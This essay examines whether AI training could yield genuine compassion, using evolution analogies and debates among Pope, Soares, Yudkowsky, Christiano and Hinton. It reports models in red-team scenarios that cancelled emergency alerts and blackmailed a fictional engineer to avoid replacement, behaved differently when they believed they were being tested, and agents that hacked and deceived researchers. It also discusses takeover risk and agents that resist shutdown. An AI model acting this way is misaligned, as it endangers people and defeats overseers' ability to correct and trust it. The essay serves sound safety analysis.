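"Want" here means that the system reliably steers towards some result, whether or not it feels anything.

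Concern for strangers is one of the ways human motives depart from fitness, which makes the analogy between evolution and AI training less gloomy. But a developer who tries to train compassion can reward only behaviour that looks compassionate. The system may acquire a different motive that produces the same behaviour during training and different behaviour later.

### How training differs from selection

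A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine how likely it is to produce each possible next word. Suppose it reads "The boy was crying, so she tried to" and gives the true next word, "comfort", a probability of 0.2. By the usual measure its error is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Training then changes every parameter slightly, in the direction that reduces the error:

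**new value = old value − η × g**

Here g is how steeply the error rises as that parameter increases, and η sets the size of the step. Researchers call this method gradient descent. If the probability of "comfort" rises to 0.25, the error falls to 1.39. After the model has learned from a vast amount of text, developers train it further by rewarding it for giving answers people prefer and for completing tasks.

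| | Selection on human ancestors | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which influence how a brain develops and learns | The parameters that produce the model's output |
| How success has its effect | People with a useful gene leave slightly more descendants | An algorithm works out how each parameter affected the score and adjusts it |
| The data | Lives spent mostly in small groups | Human writing, then set tasks and ratings of answers |
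| Who chooses the target | Nobody | The developers, who can inspect the results and change it |

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, puts most weight on the fact that selection adjusts genes that build a brain, and the brain then learns for itself. (The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it safe.) Pope estimates that a brain makes at least two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. He thinks this arrangement would predictably produce creatures whose goals have little to do with fitness. To copy it, a developer would have to build a learner whose internal goals did not refer to human values, let it make about a billion times more updates than the process that built it, and leave it unsupervised.

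He also rejects the comparison between a person in the modern world and an AI that meets a new situation after its training has ended, because the person's brain has been learning in the modern world all along. In his terms, a hunter-gatherer and a Londoner are two separate training runs of the same kind of system. A woman who pities battery hens may have learned that pity from books and friends, so we can't infer much from it about how a trained model would treat hens.

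This argument is weaker for inherited responses. If selection shaped how readily a cry arouses concern, that readiness also operates in new circumstances, such as hearing a fawn's cry, much as a model processes new inputs after training.

Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, a failure from which other car makers have nothing to learn. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, because the mechanism nearly always differs somewhere. The comparison is informative if humans diverged from fitness for a reason that training shares, rather than a peculiar one like the landmines. Training does seem to share at least one reason. Both processes act on behaviour, so neither can separate two motives that have produced the same behaviour so far.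 Evolution is therefore reasonable evidence that such a divergence can happen, but poor evidence about how likely or how large it would be in an AI.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can watch which puppies bite and breed from the others, just as a developer can look for unwanted behaviour and train against it. But the breeder sees only what the dogs do while she is there, and a developer's observations are similarly limited.

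Training also has an advantage over natural selection, because a language model has learned a great deal about what suffering is and what relieves it. Training at least has knowledge that it could connect to the model's choices. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could hardly have made them want it.

### Three claims about fitness and goodness

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks people conflate three claims that need separate support.

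The claim that humans do not optimise for fitness is hard to dispute, because people execute adaptations, as Tooby and Cosmides argued. Soares imagines an offer to replace someone's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that finds safe, fertile places by calculation, and does it better. A creature that pursued fitness would accept, but most people would refuse. Humans have multiplied enormously and might one day fill the galaxy, but that would not show that they had been aiming at fitness.

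Soares also claims that the future would be poor if an AI valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness. Soares points out that most parents would probably go on loving their children even if the children somehow lived without genomes and nothing of genetic fitness remained. So although parental love may make humans seem close to valuing fitness, it probably doesn't depend on genetic fitness.

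Suppose developers train an AI to relieve suffering, but it comes to value a low number of complaints instead. If it can only answer questions and book medical appointments, it reduces complaints by helping people. If it could also sedate people or block their messages, it could stop every complaint without helping anyone. A small error in what a system values can thus become serious as its options increase.

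The example doesn't show that training would leave such an error in place. It also assumes that nobody can intervene. If people could detect the blocked messages and switch the system off, the system would do better to help them for as long as they kept that power. Soares's second claim is therefore plausible for an AI that nobody can correct, but much less plausible if people can correct it.

His third claim is that niceness is not a standard outcome of building an intelligent system. This claim is the most debated of the three and the most directly relevant to compassion.

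### Whether kindness is a likely outcome

Yudkowsky defended a similar view in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009). He uses "empathy" for predicting another mind by making one's own brain behave like it, and "sympathy" for feeling what the other feels. He argues that brains are too complicated for people to have worked out other minds from scratch, so they use their own as a model. Sympathy could then evolve from empathy through a small change. A person who winces when her brother winces will help him in all sorts of situations, without needing any definition of what he wants. The same response later helped people to keep allies.

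Yudkowsky points out that an AI could run a separate model of a person without entering a similar state itself. He imagines a system that chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips. It would treat people as machines with levers, and might display a smile because smiling people get more cooperation. He suggests natural selection as an example of a process without sympathy, which leaves animals to die in pain because relieving their pain would bring no reproductive benefit.

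*Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, extends this argument to other evolved species. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might have evolved to track relatedness exactly, distinguishing 50% relatedness from 12.5%, and might never have developed a feeling of kinship that could extend to anyone, related or not. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that today's AIs do not face the mixture of cooperation and competition that hunter-gatherers faced.

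Yudkowsky is right that a system can predict suffering without caring about it. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents rarely passed food when they could observe a partner's hunger but weren't affected by it. But Yudkowsky stipulated that the system in his example wants paperclips, so the example can't show how often training would produce such a system.

Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that empathy arises naturally from the way mammal brains learn. A brain that has learned to expect pain from its own bleeding finger may respond similarly to the sight of someone else's. *Against empathy-by-default* replies that brains readily learn to treat similar things differently. Tofu and feta look alike, for example, but a person can form different opinions of them after a few mouthfuls. A brain could learn just as quickly that someone else's bleeding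 finger doesn't cause it pain. If so, lasting concern needs something more, such as a drive that makes another's relief rewarding.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that an AI would need very little kindness to spare people. He was commenting on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, which argues that even an indifferent AI would destroy humanity, because it could use the energy in living things or in the sun. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase a powerful AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on wild animals, on gods they don't believe in and on other things they care about slightly. An AI that cared about humanity even that slightly could spare it.

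Christiano adds that humans, the only known highly intelligent species, care a little about weaker creatures. Some explain this care as a misfiring of concern for kin, but training has its own pressures that could lead to kindness, since developers reward systems for doing what people like. He concedes that an AI would stop being kind if it trained long enough on cases where kindness was a serious disadvantage.

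Soares replies that there are many ways to care slightly about weaker creatures, and that most would not keep people alive and well. An AI might grant everyone's wishes, including disastrous ones, or replace people with something it liked better. He mentions horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after cars arrived. The remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around.

What happened to horses is consistent with both arguments. A little human affection was enough to save the species but not most of the population, and people decided how the survivors would live. Christiano makes a good argument against the claim that extinction is nearly certain, but he offers little comfort beyond that. He thinks the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people is closer to 50% than to 99%.

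### Learning compassion from human writing

Unlike Yudkowsky's paperclip system, language models begin by imitating people. Human writing is full of consolation, advice to the bereaved and stories about rescue. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that a system powerfully optimised to be indistinguishable from a human has a fundamentally safe objective, because one more human would not threaten humanity's survival.

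Human writing also contains cruelty and indifference. A contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* points out that humans range from the Buddha to Stalin, and that a model trained to imitate arbitrary people could behave like any of them under the right conditions. Developers then narrow this range by rewarding some kinds of answer. Rewarding the model for completing tasks also moves it away from imitation, so the safety argument covers only part of how current models learn.

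A model that writes kindly may also act kindly, or it may only have learned how kind people write. Experiments can distinguish these possibilities by making kindness conflict with another goal. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models control of email accounts in invented companies. In one scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

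In *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*, Egan mentions a related case in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair to avoid being replaced. The engineer was fictional. When Lynch and colleagues ran a version of this test, some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. Instructing the models not to endanger people made blackmail less frequent but didn't eliminate it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

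These scenarios were designed to leave the model few alternatives, so the percentages are not estimates of how often models do such things in ordinary use. The results do show that a model can say the right moral things and act against them. The difference between "real" and "test" runs is a particular problem for anyone who relies on tests, although the model itself sorted the runs, which may also have differed in other ways.

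More recent evidence comes from outside such scenarios. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an attack in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been told to find out how to exploit a software flaw, and they worked out how to collaborate and deceived human researchers to hide what they were doing. In September OpenAI disclosed further hacks by its agents, some of them after it had added safeguards. None of this involved a visibly suffering person, so it is evidence about honesty and obedience more than compassion. But concern for the people affected evidently was not enough to restrain the agents.

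Everyday helpfulness can't show whether a model's expressed concern guides its actions, because training rewards helpfulness directly. A better test would give an agent a long task during which it meets someone in distress and can help only by lowering its score. Researchers could vary how badly the person needs help and whether the agent has reason to think anyone is watching. If expressed concern guides action, the models that write most warmly about the person should also give up the most points to help.

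### Competition between AI systems

Even if developers trained compassionate systems, competition might remove them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection needs variation, some inheritance from one version to the next, and differences in how well variants spread. He argues that AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies and armies copy and develop the systems that perform best. If deception or disregard for people helps a system perform, systems with those traits will spread, even if nobody wants them to.

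Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms behind human altruism would protect people. Kin selection would not protect them, because an AI shares no genes with humans, and copies of one AI resemble each other far more than they resemble humans. Reciprocity requires people to have something useful to offer in return, and they might have almost nothing to offer if machines could do everything people do at lower cost.

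Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* illustrates the danger with two AI-run states whose people no longer contribute to the economy. One devotes itself to its people's pleasures, while the other spends less on people and more on resources and technology. If the first grows by 4% a year and the second by 5%, then after a century the second will have grown 2.6 times as much and may be able to take over the first.

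In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich examine Hendrycks's argument. They accept that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and produces altruism only under specific conditions, but question whether AI development is that kind of process. According to a Human Progress article, the market does weed out unsuccessful AIs, but the domestication of animals is a better analogy and leads to very different predictions. Dogs became friendly to people because people kept and bred the friendly ones.

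Training AI systems can be compared to domestication, which favours whatever traits the breeder wants. Customers prefer assistants that treat them well, which should favour kindness or at least its appearance, but an army may prefer a system that hesitates less. The analogy stops applying if AI systems design and choose their successors, since the breeder is then no longer human.

How much compassion would slow a system down also matters. The state in the example loses because it uses a large part of its growth to support its people. If keeping people alive took only a trillionth of a system's resources, as Christiano suggests it might, the slower growth would make little difference after a century. But he also thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely cause of human deaths after a takeover. In a war, a delay of a few days could decide who wins, so even a slight concern for bystanders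 might be a serious handicap.

### Hinton's proposal for maternal instincts

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that AI needs something like maternal instincts. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with "maternal instincts"* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control. He thinks trying to dominate something cleverer than ourselves won't work. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such an instinct.

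TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具* (2026) reports that Hinton raised the idea again at a summit in New York, and that this led to a dispute with cognitive scientists. Ma reports that in September 2026 he said present systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, not people's well-being. He made the case again in Tenerife on 20 October.

Parental care depends on things that training doesn't automatically supply. Selection acts against parents who neglect their babies. To create an equivalent pressure, developers would have to make a model's score depend on how people fare over years, which is much harder to measure than whether they liked an answer. Mothers also inherit brain circuits and hormones that make a baby's cry hard to ignore. A model usually learns about distress from text, which is easy to fake, and training would have to create whatever makes the model respond to distress.

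A baby also has only limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed, but she decides what it eats and where it lives. Selection favours maternal care only up to a point, and parents in many species abandon their young in bad conditions. An AI that faithfully copied parental care would therefore copy these limits too. The care Hinton wants from AI is closer to a human ideal of motherhood than to what selection typically produces.

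In 2025 Hinton thought that such a motive would mostly last in a system that could rewrite its own code, because caring AI mothers would not want people to die. The reasoning is sound for deliberate changes. A father who could take a pill to stop caring about his baby, and so sleep better, would refuse it because he cares about the baby. But the reasoning applies only if the concern is an ultimate desire. A system that helped people as a means to approval would stop helping once it had an easier way to get approval.

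A system that rewrites its own code could also lose the motive by accident. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of destroying the motive without the system noticing, the chance of the motive surviving 100 rewrites would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. By October 2026 Hinton was less confident. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would persist in a system able to change its own code. He still thought they had to try, and told an interviewer that "we're toast" otherwise.

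Other researchers object to the proposal for different reasons. Egan reports that Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, called it the wrong framing and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection applies even if the maternal instinct works perfectly, because people might remain dependants for good, whereas children grow up and leave their mothers' care. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than instil human values. That does not explain why a much more capable AI would keep collaborating, which is the problem Hinton was trying to solve.

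Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity* reports that he considers the idea a simplified version of his own, which is to build systems that can act only to achieve set objectives within fixed guardrails. These would include empathy, obedience to humans, and simple rules such as not running people over. He compares them to the instincts that evolution gave parents, which also lead people to look after helpless animals of other species. A designer can specify fairly well what counts as running someone over, but empathy is much harder to specify. LeCun mentions with approval that instincts spread to new cases, but this tendency also makes their effects hard to predict.

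### Whether a machine needs something like pain

A human mother who responds to her baby's pain has felt pain herself. Some researchers think a machine could not care about anyone without something similar, which raises the question of what in a machine could serve the same function as pain.

Some machines already perform part of the function of pain. A phone that slows down when its processor overheats detects a threat and reduces it, much as nociception can trigger a reflex. The error signal in training makes a model less likely to repeat a mistake, as the memory of a burn does for an animal. But the signal doesn't protect the model from damage, and it usually stops when training ends. Neither example resembles the behavior of a wounded animal that guards its leg for days and weighs the injury against its hunger.

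In *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain* (2021), Oren Kolodny, Roy Moyal and Shimon Edelman note that engineers can motivate a learning system by giving it a suitable reward function, which seems to leave feelings without a function. They propose a role for pain in systems where several parts, called actors, bid for control of behaviour. Every actor can exaggerate its bids, but exaggeration stops being worthwhile if a bid uses up something the actor needs. On their account, pain would reflect what the bids use up.

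Suppose an actor within an animal protects a sore leg and can make a high bid for control by giving up 5 units. Control is worth 10 units to it when the leg is badly hurt and 2 when the leg is stiff, so it gains from bidding high only when the injury is serious. The animal can therefore trust a high bid. This gives pain a more specific job than motivation in general. But a computer could also take units from its actors by subtracting numbers from an account, and the arithmetic doesn't explain why the loss would hurt.

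The same caution applies to any penalty in training. Suppose a robot takes exactly 100 steps and scores 1 for each step without damage and 0 for each step with it. If the designer subtracts 10 from every score, the robot gets −9 or −10 for each step. It should learn the same behaviour, because the difference between the two scores is unchanged, yet every score is now a penalty. If negative scores amounted to suffering, the designer could end the robot's suffering by adding a constant. Felt suffering is a state that is bad for the one who has it. A machine might suffer, but a penalty signal is not evidence that it does, because the signal is a quantity that changes behaviour.

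Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that care can grow out of having a vulnerable body. Their ideal agent is part of the world it acts in, so events can damage its sensors, its limbs and even the process by which it makes decisions. It can also die, in the sense of entering a state from which it can never act again. To avoid this, it tries to maximise its "empowerment", the influence its actions have over what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach:

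**empowerment = log₂ (number of reachable states)**

An agent that can reach eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits. An injury that leaves it four states reduces this to 2 bits, and death, which leaves it one, reduces it to 0. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that a predicted fall in the agent's ability to avoid such dead ends would act as a negative feeling. If the agent couldn't resolve the problem at once, it would experience "stress", which signals that its habits or its model of the world need to change. This mechanism serves more of pain's functions than an ordinary penalty does, because it operates throughout the agent's life and concerns its own survival.

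Some researchers think an agent that tries to keep its options open will develop concern for others, because other agents can expand or restrict those options. An agent that depends on its companions benefits from keeping them able to function, and it may come to treat reliable partners almost as part of itself. As support, the researchers cite a simulation with an agent and a pet. The agent tried to keep the widest possible variety of future actions and states, and it gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move about more.

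But the agent did this only when its designers had included the pet's states among those it was trying to vary. Yoshida and Man's agents, which Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite, likewise needed a built-in link to their partner's hunger. Both results suggest that vulnerability alone doesn't produce care, and that somebody or something has to link one agent's needs to another's, as selection did in animals.

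Care that rests on mutual dependence also ends when the other agent has nothing to offer. A robot that cared in this way would have good reasons to repair a robot it works with but none to sit with a dying patient, though Christov-Moore and colleagues include care of the elderly among the intended uses. Their proposal would also deliberately install a drive to survive, the drive Hinton fears most. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that wants to survive might resist being switched off, but they suspect that a powerful agent with no stake in the world would be more dangerous.

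People born unable to feel pain provide some evidence on whether caring about pain requires having felt it. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues found that such people judged the pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone else. But they underestimated pain when they watched videos of injuries without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction. So a person can recognise pain from its outward signs without having felt it, but may miss it when those signs are absent. These people had still felt fear and grief and had bodies that could die, so the finding doesn't show that an agent with no vulnerability could do as well.
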